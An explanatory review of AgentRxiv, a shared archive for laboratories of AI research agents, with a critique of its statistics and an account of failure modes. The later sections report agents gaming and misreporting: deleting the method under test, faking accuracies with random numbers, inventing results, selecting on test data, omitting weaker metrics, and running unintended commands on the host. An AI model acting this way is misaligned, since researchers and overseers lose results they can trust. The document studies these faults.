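# AgentRxiv: a shared preprint server for autonomous research agents

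## How the laboratories and the shared server work

AgentRxiv is a software framework that gives laboratories of AI research agents a shared archive of papers to search and add to. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search, write and run code, and act on the results. A laboratory is a team of these agents that takes a research task all the way to a written paper. Samuel Schmidgall of Johns Hopkins University and Michael Moor of ETH Zurich released the framework in March 2025. They modeled it on arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review, and on its biological and medical counterparts, bioRxiv and medRxiv.

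Agents that do research from start to finish existed before AgentRxiv. The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues presented in 2024, generated ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments, wrote the paper and had an automated reviewer grade it. Agent Laboratory, which Schmidgall built with a group mostly from the chipmaker AMD, followed in early 2025. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) object that such systems work in isolation. A laboratory could read what humans had published, but not another laboratory's findings or its own earlier results. Science mostly advances by small additions to earlier work, and a system that starts afresh with every paper can't build on earlier work this way.

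AgentRxiv leaves the laboratories almost unchanged. It runs on Agent Laboratory with the same prompts and adds a shared server for storing and searching finished papers.

### From a research direction to a finished paper

A human first tells the agents what to work on, so they are less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. Agent Laboratory normally starts from a specific research idea. AgentRxiv gave it only a direction, "Improve accuracy on MATH-500 using reasoning and prompt engineering", and left the ideas to the agents. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, each with a final answer that a program can check. Prompt engineering means changing a model's instructions without changing the model itself. The laboratory's job was to improve on two reference methods. Zero-shot prompting, the simplest method, gives the model the problem with no worked examples.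 Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers.

The human gives the laboratory notes as well as a research direction. The notes for this experiment are in MATH_agentrxiv.yaml, a configuration file in Schmidgall's code repository *Agent Laboratory* (2025). They require exactly one experiment per paper, on all 500 problems, and include a working sample program that loads the problems, sends a zero-shot prompt and grades the answers. They also give the baseline, 70.2%, with an instruction not to measure it again, so every paper compares its result with a number that the laboratory did not measure itself. This leaves the agents to invent the prompting method and write the code that carries it out.

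The research agents run on o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They experiment on gpt-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, and try to raise its score on MATH-500. Both models run on OpenAI's machines, so Schmidgall and Moor could do all their experiments from one MacBook Pro.

Agent Laboratory has two modes. In co-pilot mode, a person reviews the work at the end of each stage and either approves it or sends it back with comments. In autonomous mode, the stages run one after another without this review. Schmidgall and Moor used autonomous mode, with a human involved only at the end to check code and outputs before they reported an accuracy.

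In the first stage, an agent in the role of a PhD student reviews the literature. The roles ("PhD", "Postdoc", "Professor" and two kinds of engineer) are different instructions to the same underlying model. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave the PhD agent three commands: fetch summaries of papers that match a query, fetch the full text of one paper, or add a paper to its review. With AgentRxiv, the agent also searches the archive. Schmidgall and Moor describe a review of five papers from arXiv and five from the archive, but the released code doesn't require this split. Each search returns up to five papers from each source, and the review ends once the agent has added five papers in total, from either source. A laboratory could therefore fill its whole review with other agents' work or include none of it.

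The PhD and Postdoc agents then talk until they have a plan, which the Postdoc agent submits. Two engineer agents write the code that loads the data. This is a small task here because the notes already contain that code.

A module by the name of mle-solver writes the experiment itself. It works in a loop:

1. It asks o3-mini for a complete program, based on the plan and the literature review, and runs it.
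2. If the program crashes, it sends the code and the error message back to the model with a request for a repair.
3. If the program runs, another call to the model compares the plan, the code and the printed output, and returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. It then revises the program, either by editing a range of lines or by replacing the whole file, and keeps the new version if it scores higher.

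The score in the third step is a language model's judgment of how well the program carried out the plan, not the program's accuracy on MATH-500. The output shown to the model normally includes that accuracy, but a less accurate program can still score higher if it follows its plan more closely.

Schmidgall and Moor kept this loop very short. Their appendix lists three mle-solver steps per paper, which in the released code are one initial program and two rounds of revision. They allowed two repair attempts, compared with three in Agent Laboratory, and one step for the module that revises the written paper. They expect that more mle-solver steps would have produced substantially larger gains, which seems plausible, but they did not test it.

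Once the PhD and Postdoc agents agree on what the results mean, a module called paper-solver writes the paper. It creates eight empty sections, from abstract to discussion, in the typesetting language LaTeX and fills them one at a time, searching arXiv again for papers to cite. Then it edits the draft line by line. The draft must compile after each edit, and a language model grades it using the review form from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the released code, the grade is a weighted sum in which the overall rating has a weight of 1.0, contribution 0.4, presentation 0.2 and soundness only 0.1.

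This grader scores papers higher than human reviewers do. Schmidgall and colleagues asked ten doctoral students to review 15 papers that Agent Laboratory had written without human help. The students gave an average of 3.8 out of 10, and the automated reviewer gave 6.1, slightly above the average score for papers that NeurIPS accepts. The human scores also did not predict the automated ones, so the grade is weak evidence even for choosing between two drafts.

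Finally, the laboratory uploads its paper. As soon as the writing stage ends, the released code copies the last PDF it compiled into the server's folder, whatever its grade. An earlier version may have had a higher grade. Three simulated reviewers read the paper after the upload. Their criticism could send the laboratory back to its experiments, but the default setting skips that step. The laboratory then begins its next paper, and in the main experiments it continued until it had written 40.

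### How the archive finds a paper

AgentRxiv is a local web application, not a public website. It runs on the researcher's own computer, alongside the laboratories that use it. A person can read the papers in a browser, while the agents query it through an interface that returns structured data. A new paper becomes available immediately to every connected laboratory, including those in the middle of a project.

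When a PDF arrives, the server extracts its text and stores it. To search, the server uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The released server program, app.py, uses a small open model, *all MiniLM L6 v2*, which produces 384 numbers per text. The server computes one embedding for the agent's query and one for each stored paper, and then compares them by cosine similarity:

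cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the query's embedding and p is the paper's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so that only the direction of the lists matters. A value of 1 means both point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

For example, if embeddings had three numbers instead of 384, the query might be (1, 2, 0), paper A (2, 3, 1) and paper B (0, 1, 3). For paper A, the numerator is 1×2 + 2×3 + 0×1 = 8 and the denominator is √5 × √14, or about 8.37, which gives a similarity of 0.96. For paper B, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is √5 × √10, or about 7.07, which gives 0.28, so the server would rank paper A first.

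Now suppose that paper A reports an accuracy that came from a broken program, while paper B's result is sound. The order stays the same. Schmidgall and Moor describe a ranking by relevance and mention no filter for correctness. In the code, the search function sorts by similarity alone, and the database stores only each paper's identification number, file name and text. It has no field for a reviewer's grade, a successful replication or a human's approval. Human preprint servers don't certify results either, but their readers can go by an author's reputation, citations or public criticism, which the archive doesn't provide to its agents.

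The embedding model, *all MiniLM L6 v2*, by default cuts off any input after 256 word pieces (words or fragments of words), according to its model card. Since app.py passes it the whole paper as a single input, the ranking probably uses only the title and most of the abstract. The methods and the table of results would then not affect whether another laboratory finds the paper.

The searching agent gets back a file name and a five-sentence summary for each of the top five papers. In the released code, gpt-4o mini writes these summaries, so the stronger model's first information about earlier work comes from the weaker one. The agent can then request the full text. It can't easily tell old papers from new ones, because the program labels each archive paper with the search date instead of the upload date.

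Anyone who repeats the experiment with MATH_agentrxiv.yaml as published will get 40 papers from a single laboratory that neither searches the archive nor uploads to it. The file switches parallel laboratories off, and the *Agent Laboratory* program enables the archive only in parallel mode. Schmidgall and Moor may have run their single laboratory from a different version of the code, or in parallel mode with the number of laboratories set to one.

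### What a paper can contain: Simultaneous Divergence Averaging

The papers in the archive are mostly recipes for prompting. The best one from the single laboratory, with an accuracy of 78.2%, is Simultaneous Divergence Averaging (SDA). It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each next word. At low temperature the model nearly always takes the likeliest word, and at high temperature its answers vary more. For each mathematics problem, SDA goes through these steps:

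1. Send the problem to the model twice, with chain-of-thought prompts. One call, the "Precise Solver", runs at low temperature, and the other, the "Creative Evaluator", at high temperature.
2. Extract from each response the final answer and the confidence scores that the model attached to it.
3. Compute an embedding of each full response and take the cosine similarity of the two, by the same formula that the archive uses for its search.
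4. If the similarity reaches a threshold, keep the answer with the higher combined confidence.
5. If it falls short, send the model a further prompt to reconcile the two responses, and use the answer that comes out.

Suppose the low-temperature call gives 24 with a confidence of 0.9, the high-temperature call gives 36 with a confidence of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.8. SDA returns 24 and stops if the similarity is 0.91, but makes the third call if it is 0.65. Schmidgall and Moor call the threshold "dynamically calibrated" but don't give a rule for calibrating it.

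The example also shows that SDA, oddly, measures whether the two responses read alike rather than whether they reach the same answer. If two solutions match almost word for word but differ in their answers because of an arithmetic error in the last line, SDA will select the more confident one without further checking. Two correct solutions that use different methods may trigger the third call unnecessarily. Comparing the final answers directly would seem the more obvious test.

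SDA also makes two or three calls per problem where zero-shot prompting makes one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts. Sampling several lines of reasoning and combining them is also the basis of self-consistency, an older and well-known method that takes the most common answer among many samples. The laboratory that wrote the SDA paper had work on self-consistency in its literature review.

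Schmidgall and Moor ran the abstracts of the best papers through three plagiarism detectors, which found no copying, and then inspected papers by hand. They concluded that some of the stronger methods had elements of novelty, but that these were "primarily perturbations of existing algorithms". They consider SDA "potentially novel".

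## What sharing papers did to accuracy, speed and cost

Schmidgall and Moor first had one laboratory write 40 papers one after another, with access to an archive of its earlier papers. They then repeated this without the archive. Finally, they ran three laboratories at the same time, each writing 40 papers, with a shared archive. In each experiment, they tracked the highest accuracy that any paper so far had achieved with gpt-4o mini on MATH-500.

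The AgentRxiv paper mostly reports relative improvement, which is the gain divided by the baseline. A rise from 70.2% to 78.2% is 8.0 percentage points, or a relative improvement of 11.4%. On a test of 500 questions, one percentage point is five questions. The table gives the main results as relative improvement, percentage points and number of questions.

| Result on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Gain in points | Extra questions right | Relative improvement |
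|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot baseline | 70.2% | – | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 71.4% | 1.2 | 6 | 1.7% |
| One laboratory, no archive | 73.8% | 3.6 | 18 | 5.1% |
| Three additional sequential runs, average | 77.4% | 7.2 | 36 | 10.3% |
| One laboratory with archive (SDA) | 78.2% | 8.0 | 40 | 11.4% |
| Three parallel laboratories, average | 78.7% | 8.5 | 42.5 | 12.1% |
| Three parallel laboratories, best | 79.8% | 9.6 | 48 | 13.7% |

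### One laboratory, with and without its earlier papers

The single laboratory's first record-setting methods, such as Context-Aware Recursive Uncertainty Calibration, scored about 71%, no better than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Meta-Mirror Prompting then reached 72.8% and Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Verification 74.6%. The laboratory reached 76.2% after 23 papers, and SDA eventually raised that to 78.2%.

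Schmidgall and Moor removed the archive by cutting the number of archive papers in each literature review from five to zero. The laboratory could still search arXiv. Its best score stalled at 73.4% to 73.8% after about the tenth paper. The laboratory with the archive finished 4.4 points higher, a difference of 22 questions. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the archive helped.

The strength of this comparison is less clear. Schmidgall and Moor don't say how many times they ran the laboratory without the archive, and the two figures could come from two runs or from two steps of one run. According to the paper, each review also covered ten papers with the archive but only five without it, so part of the gap may come from reading more papers, whatever their source. A run with ten arXiv papers per review would have tested this.

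There is some direct evidence that agents built on earlier work. Without being instructed to, the laboratory wrote Meta-Mirror Prompting 2 as a successor to Meta-Mirror Prompting, and an improved version of a method called Progressive Confidence Cascade. The evidence is weaker for SDA, the best method of the sequential run. Schmidgall and Moor name five works from the literature review behind SDA, all written by humans. The list may be incomplete, and SDA resembles an earlier method from the same laboratory, Dual-Role Divergence Prompting, but Schmidgall and Moor don't show that SDA drew on papers in the archive.

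### Three laboratories with a common archive

The parallel laboratories had the same settings and research direction, and nobody coordinated them. Their best method scored 79.8%, compared with 78.2% for SDA, a difference of eight questions out of 500. The paper's appendix describes SDA but not the higher-scoring method.

Comparing these two scores favors the parallel design, because its score is the best of 120 papers and the sequential score is the best of 40. A fairer comparison uses averages. The three parallel laboratories averaged 78.7%, and three additional sequential laboratories that Schmidgall and Moor ran averaged 77.4%, a difference of 1.3 points, or six to seven questions. This is also the only comparison that is relevant to sharing *between* laboratories, since a sequential laboratory can already read its own papers.

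One laboratory accounts for much of that difference. If the best of the three scored 79.8% and the three averaged 78.7%, the other two averaged about 78.2%, the same as the first sequential run.

The paper reports a larger advantage than its scores support. It puts the parallel design 3.4% ahead of the three additional sequential runs, but the average scores, 78.7% and 77.4%, give a relative improvement of 1.7%. Even the best parallel score is only 3.1% above the sequential average. On their project page, Schmidgall and Moor say that the parallel average was 2.4% higher, but they appear to have subtracted the average sequential score from the best parallel score. The paper's introduction also credits the three parallel laboratories with a 6.0% gain. In the results section, that figure is the gain for the single laboratory with its archive over the same laboratory without it.

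### How much could be chance

Schmidgall and Moor checked by hand the code behind the accuracies they report, so the concern here is luck rather than invented numbers. They give one score per method and no error bars. A rough error follows from the size of the test. If a method answers a share p of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.019

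or about 1.9 points. A second sample of 500 similar questions would quite often give a score two points higher or lower.

Both methods in each comparison answer the same 500 questions, so an easy set raises both scores and changes the difference between them little. With separate sets of questions, the errors in the two scores would add together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models question by question and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of a difference is about as large as that of a single score. By this rule, the 8.0 points between SDA and the baseline are about four standard errors, far too many to be chance in a single comparison. The 4.4 points between the runs with and without the archive are a little over two standard errors, and the 1.6 points between the best parallel method and SDA are less than one.

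However, each laboratory score is the highest of many, selected on the same questions used to report it. A curve of the best score so far can only stay level or rise, even if the laboratory learns nothing. When Schmidgall and Moor write that accuracy "steadily increases with each additional research paper", they are describing the best score so far, not the score of a typical paper.

If all 40 methods were equally good, the best score would typically be about 2.9 points too high through luck alone. Wang's rule implies that the methods share about half of the variance in each score, which leaves an independent error of 1.9 / √2, or about 1.3 points. The highest of 40 random draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so 40 methods with a true accuracy of 75.3% would typically produce a "best" method at 78.2%. With 120 draws, the inflation would be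 about half a point larger. That extra half point is a third of the gap between the best parallel method and SDA.

These figures are probably too high. Many of the papers failed and could not have set the record, and luck contributes less to the winning score when methods differ in real quality. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in their own software for automatically choosing machine-learning models, which had used the test data to pick winners. The inflation grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a standard formula predicted, because the candidates shared their test items. Sharing test items should reduce the inflation less for language models, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next and two methods don't share this noise. On MATH-500, Wang found that this noise is typically more than twice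 as large as the noise from the choice of questions.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) offers a closer parallel. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, kept each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions, and also tested it on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. MATH-500 is about twice that size, so an inflation of one to three points seems a reasonable guess for AgentRxiv. That would leave most of the 8.0-point gain but could erase the best parallel method's 1.6-point advantage.

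The run without the archive partly answers the objection. Its record was also a best score on the same 500 questions, so it should be inflated by a similar amount, and the inflation should mostly drop out of the 4.4-point gap. The first sequential run and three more averaged 77.6% with the archive, so 78.2% was not a fluke. But the spread of scores without the archive is missing. If Schmidgall and Moor ran the laboratory only once that way, it may have had a bad run. Another problem is that the archive passes on which prompts scored well on these questions, so a laboratory that reads it may fit the test more closely.

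The archive probably helped a laboratory improve on its own work, but these runs can't establish by how much. The evidence that laboratories gained from one another is much weaker. It rests on a 1.3-point difference between two groups of three, and Schmidgall and Moor report only the average for the sequential group, not its three scores.

Repeating the measurements would have reduced the error. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran published reasoning models several times each with different random seeds. For models that scored between 76% and 80% on MATH-500, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.3 to 1.8 points. Variation at the upper end of that range is enough to reverse the order of SDA and the best parallel method. Testing on new questions would have been better still, because it would also have removed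 the inflation from selection. MATH-500 is a sample from a test set of 5,000 problems, so another 4,500 similar problems were available. A score on those would have a standard error of about 0.6 points.

### Whether SDA works elsewhere

Schmidgall and Moor also tested SDA on questions from other subjects. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, MMLU-Pro covers 14 fields from philosophy to computer science, and MedQA comes from the US medical licensing exam. With SDA, gpt-4o mini rose from 36.4% to 38.9% on GPQA, from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 74.9% to 81.6% on MedQA. The average gain was 5.6 points, or 9.3% in relative terms. The GPQA result means little by itself because the test has 198 questions, so a gain of 2.5 points is only five more correct answers.

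These tests count in SDA's favor, since the laboratory had not used any of their questions to select it. Schmidgall and Moor also tried SDA on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Over all five models and four benchmarks, the average relative improvement was 3.3%, or about 2.5 percentage points. Every model improved when averaged over the benchmarks, but gpt-4o mini gained the most, at 5.9%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the least, at 2.2%. On MATH-500, where the laboratory had found the method, the five-model average rose by only 1.2% in relative terms, and on GPQA it fell by 1.1%.

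The paper doesn't list the other four models' results separately for each benchmark, but their average change can be calculated if gpt-4o mini gained as much in this test as in the earlier ones. On MATH-500, the five-model average rose from 82.3% to 83.3%, a total gain of 5 points across the five models. If gpt-4o mini gained 8 points, the other four lost 3 points in total, an average of about 0.8 each. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives the last column below.

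| Benchmark | Gain for gpt-4o mini (points) | Average gain, five models | Implied average gain, other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +8.0 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | +2.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | +7.7 | +3.6 | +2.6 |
| MedQA | +6.7 | +6.0 | +5.8 |

SDA carried over well to medical questions but, on this reading, slightly lowered the other four models' accuracy on the mathematics problems the agents had designed it for. Those models had less room to improve because they started at about 85%, but that can't explain a drop in accuracy.

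The premise may be wrong, though, because the paper's scores for gpt-4o mini are inconsistent. The four separate scores average 61.2% without SDA and 67.4% with it, a gain of 6.2 points. The comparison across models gives 64.5% and 68.3%, a gain of 3.8 points. Perhaps Schmidgall and Moor reran the tests and got different results. If gpt-4o mini gained only about 5 points in this comparison, the other four models would have broken even on MATH-500. Both explanations weaken the case for SDA, because either it failed to help stronger models on MATH-500 or its gain on the original model was much smaller the second time.

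These comparisons also all lack a baseline that matches SDA's two or three calls per question. The only two baselines for gpt-4o mini, zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, each make a single call.

Extra attempts alone can raise accuracy considerably. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that self-consistency raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 48.7% to 55.9% on MATH-500. This 7.2-point gain from a generic method is nearly as large as SDA's 8.0 points. The gains aren't directly comparable, because Llama started from a much lower score and the benefit depends on the number of answers. But SDA still needed a comparison with plain self-consistency at three calls per question. Without one, it is hard to say how much of its gain came from the agents' design and how much from the extra calls.

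This weakens the case for SDA more than the case for the archive, because the laboratory without the archive could also invent methods that used several calls, and its accuracy still stopped at 73.8%.

### Speed and cost

According to Schmidgall and Moor, the parallel laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. The count of seven is almost certainly per laboratory, because the horizontal axis of their chart has marks at 10, 20 and 30, which fits the 40 papers that each laboratory wrote but not the total of 120. With three laboratories working at about the same pace, the archive would have held roughly 21 papers by then, which is hardly an improvement on the single laboratory's 23.

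The parallel design saved time. Its papers took 1.36 hours on average, so seven take about 9.5 hours, compared with about 29 hours for the 23 sequential papers. But sharing may not be the reason, because the fastest of three laboratories that never communicate will usually reach a given score sooner than a single laboratory would. Separating the two effects would require knowing when the first of the three additional sequential runs passed 76.2%, which the paper doesn't report.

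The parallel experiment as a whole did not finish sooner than the single laboratory either. The three laboratories took 57.3, 64.0 and 42.4 hours to write their 40 papers each, and the single laboratory took 50.6 hours. Individual papers took from about five minutes to almost 12 hours. Schmidgall and Moor attribute the long average mainly to the 500 test problems that each experiment had to run.

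The single laboratory cost $92.0, or $2.30 per paper, and the three parallel ones cost $279.6 in total, or $2.33 per paper. The AgentRxiv paper nevertheless gives an average of $3.11, which would come to about $373 for 120 papers. The runs outside these totals may have been more expensive, but Schmidgall and Moor don't explain the difference. All three averages are well below the cost of about $15 per paper that Schmidgall and Moor cite for The AI Scientist. The AgentRxiv amounts cover the use of the models, not the hours that people spent checking code and results.

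Schmidgall and Moor describe the parallel design as a trade-off, with faster discovery at a higher cost and some duplicated experiments. Almost all of the extra cost came from running more laboratories. Three separate laboratories at $92.0 each would have cost $276.0, and sharing an archive added only $3.6.

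## How false results arose and what caught them

Some of the laboratories' papers reported results that did not match their experiments. Schmidgall and Moor call this hallucination, the usual term for plausible but false output from a language model, and say it was arguably the most common problem they faced while developing AgentRxiv. They don't say how many papers it affected. Most of the causes they describe begin with a program crashing.

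### From a crash to a false result

When a program crashed, the repair step often did whatever would make the error go away. Sometimes it deleted the failing code, even when that code was the method under test, or used a placeholder for the core of the algorithm. The program then ran but no longer tested the idea in the plan.

Suppose a plan calls for comparing two responses to each problem, but the comparison code crashes. A repair could replace the comparison with a line that always reports agreement. The program would then finish and print an accuracy, but for a simpler method than the one in the paper.

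In worse cases, the system ran no experiment. The repair step, or occasionally another part of the system, wrote code that printed realistic progress messages and used random values to produce an accuracy high enough to beat existing methods. People could detect this only by reading the code.

The model could also invent results when writing the paper. Sometimes the code was intact but kept crashing until the laboratory ran out of attempts. The model then usually wrote, correctly, that the laboratory had not properly tested the method, but in some papers it filled in realistic numbers that no program had produced.

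Other plans were impossible to carry out. Agents proposed methods that depend on setting the temperature for OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, which don't let users set it. The program crashed, the repair step removed the temperature setting, and the paper described the method as if the setting had worked. The agents had no way to change the plan once the experiments had begun. SDA would fail in this way on o3-mini, because it relies on two calls with different temperatures. The published SDA results avoid the problem, since gpt-4o mini accepts a temperature and Schmidgall and Moor left reasoning models out of their wider tests.

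A "large percentage" of the experiments failed, with an accuracy of about 0%. Bugs that don't crash the program never reach the repair step, and with so few rounds of revision, the laboratory often went ahead with broken code. These failures are easy to spot because gpt-4o mini scores 70.2% with no special method. Even so, a later laboratory that finds one in the archive might reject a good idea because its code was broken.

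The agents also often wrote a command that shut down the whole research run, until Schmidgall and Moor added a filter to remove it. Sometimes the agents ran unintended system commands on the host computer, mostly to install missing software.

Schmidgall and Moor suspect that some of the invented results come from reward hacking, which means raising a system's score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. The laboratory keeps the draft with the best grade under the NeurIPS criteria, so if claiming a higher accuracy earns a better grade, this selection will favor exaggeration.

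They present this as speculation and did not test it. It is plausible, given that the automated grader is much more generous than human reviewers and gives soundness little weight. But the laboratories revised each paper only once, which left few drafts to choose from. The conjecture also can't explain the fake outputs, which arose before there was any paper to grade. A simple test would give the grader two copies of a paper that differ only in reported accuracy.

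### What the human check covered

Before reporting an accuracy, people read the program's output and the code that produced it. This should catch a missing algorithm or a random number in place of a score, so the published accuracies are much more trustworthy than the agents' own papers.

It is less clear how thorough the check was. The two main experiments produced 160 papers, and Schmidgall and Moor don't say how many programs they inspected or rejected. They cite their charts for the single laboratory as examples of checked results, but not the chart for the three parallel laboratories. That may be an oversight, since they describe the check as a general rule.

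People can also miss false results. Schmidgall and Moor cite the AI CUDA Engineer, a 2025 system that wrote code for graphics chips. It used a memory exploit to get around its own verification program, and its developers did not notice at first.

The check did not necessarily protect the archive. Other laboratories could read each new paper immediately, and Schmidgall and Moor don't say that they removed false ones. A laboratory may therefore have built on a method whose accuracy was invented, though the new method's score would still be real if a person verified it. False papers would probably make an archive less useful, so they are unlikely to explain the 4.4-point advantage of the laboratory that had an archive. But they weaken the claim that each generation of papers built on the insights of the last, because some of those insights may have been wrong.

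AgentRxiv, as released, doesn't require anyone to vouch for a paper before other agents use it. Schmidgall and Moor call for clear human accountability, and note that leading journals don't accept AI systems as authors because such systems can't consent to a text, verify it or take responsibility for it. They propose a verification module that would combine automated checks with selective human review, but the released version doesn't include it.

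### Novelty and plagiarism

A paper can report a real result and still present an old idea as new. Three plagiarism detectors found no copying in the best papers, but they checked only the abstracts, and none used AI. Such tools mainly look for matching text, and a language model can easily describe a known method in new words.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, show how much such tools can miss. They asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that resembled AI-written research documents, whereas experts in novelty studies usually just rate how original an idea seems. The experts judged 24% of the 50 documents to be plagiarized, and the original authors confirmed these cases. The share rises to 36% if unconfirmed cases are included. (The AgentRxiv paper misreports the second figure as the share of ideas with "unverified claims".) Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism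 checker, and OpenScholar, an AI tool for searching scientific literature, caught none of the test cases. A clean result from three simpler detectors is therefore very weak evidence of originality.

Schmidgall and Moor learned more by comparing methods. They asked Deep Research, OpenAI's search agent, for the work closest to SDA's methodology. Its results included Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, published a month before AgentRxiv, which samples several answers and gives more weight to those in which the model is more confident. SDA also samples more than one answer and prefers the confident one. Its most distinctive feature seems to be the similarity test for making a third call. This fits their general finding that the better methods were mostly variations on existing ones. They made this comparison only for SDA and acknowledge that other papers may lack novelty.

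### An outside audit of Agent Laboratory

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory, the software that writes AgentRxiv's papers, for four kinds of bad practice. They also tested The AI Scientist v2, the successor to the 2024 system. Their audit did not involve a shared archive.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The agents must write a program that learns the rule from labeled examples.

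**Choice of benchmarks.** Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 datasets. They had random names and appeared in a new order each time, with the best previous score beside each name. A system could make success easier by picking datasets with high scores. Agent Laboratory did not do this, but its choices were hardly better reasoned. It took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs that made a selection, while a random choice would produce those four once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist v2 did favor easy datasets, which made up 47.1% of its choices when it saw the previous scores and 18.0% when it didn't. AgentRxiv avoided this problem because humans had chosen MATH-500 in advance.

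**Data leakage.** A system that trains on its test data gets a score that means little. To detect this, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a perfect program should then score only about 80% or 70%, and a score well above that would suggest it had seen the test labels. Agent Laboratory passed, staying below the limit in 19 of 20 runs. In the other, it scored 71.0% against a limit of 70% because it had used only part of the data. In another run it made up its own dataset, apparently to save time. Neither run's paper disclosed this.

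According to a summary of Kasirzadeh's talk on the audit, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025), the systems peek at test data, but the audit found that neither system did. The more common problem for Agent Laboratory was poor performance on the task itself. In seven of the 20 runs, its test accuracy was below 54%, when random guessing would give 50%.

**Choice of metrics.** The agents could report two versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to examples with many different shapes and the other to examples with many different colors. Luo and colleagues added wrong labels that lowered one accuracy more than the other, to test whether the agents would omit the lower one. The order in which the instructions listed the metrics affected the agents' choice more than the results did. When the shape metric came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including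 the ten in which it was lower. When the color metric came first, it reported both in 17 runs and only the shape metric in three. The omitted color accuracy was lower in those three runs, but they are too few to establish a pattern, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

**Selection on test results.** Agent Laboratory did badly when Luo and colleagues checked whether the language model that scores each version of an experiment uses test results. They took 20 projects with five versions each, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test results, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. If the scoring model ignored test results, its choices would stay the same.

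| Version chosen by the scoring model | Original results | Test results reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The scoring model clearly responded to test results, even when the other evidence contradicted them. The AI Scientist v2 was worse, choosing the bottom version 49% of the time after the reversal. These findings lend some support to Schmidgall and Moor's conjecture about reward hacking, although they concern the grading of experiments, not written papers. This sensitivity to test results also adds a layer of selection to AgentRxiv's results, beyond picking the best of 40 papers, because the laboratories had no separate validation questions and saw their MATH-500 scores after every run.

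Luo and colleagues also measured how well an automated reviewer could detect the four faults. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Given the code and the logs from the whole research process as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. Luo and colleagues had planted some of the faults by hand, so the exact rates may not hold for faults that arise naturally. Still, the result is a concern for an archive like AgentRxiv's, which gives laboratories the text of each other's papers but not the code or the logs.

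### How much newer agents fabricate

AgentRxiv's agents ran on a model from early 2025, and newer agents vary in how much they share its faults. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents do research on their own with only brief guidelines. The agents were Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code and output files.

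| Share of each agent's 39 papers | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods that don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the question | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The first row includes invented numbers but also lesser faults, such as a setting in the paper that differs from the one in the code. In one of the serious cases, a Kimi Code program hard-coded its benchmark results and produced "measurements" by sampling around them, much like the random accuracies in AgentRxiv. In another, a Claude Code paper claimed an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs when the files supported only 20.

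Codex had the cleanest record, partly because it attempted less. It often ran a narrow experiment, made modest claims and presented the work as a pilot study. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Codex runs for eight of the areas with more computing power, using eight faster graphics chips instead of one, but the average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

As in the audit by Luo and colleagues, the papers looked better to a reviewer who couldn't see the files. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. When the three agents reviewed the same papers with access to code and logs, Claude Code's average dropped by 0.85 points. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

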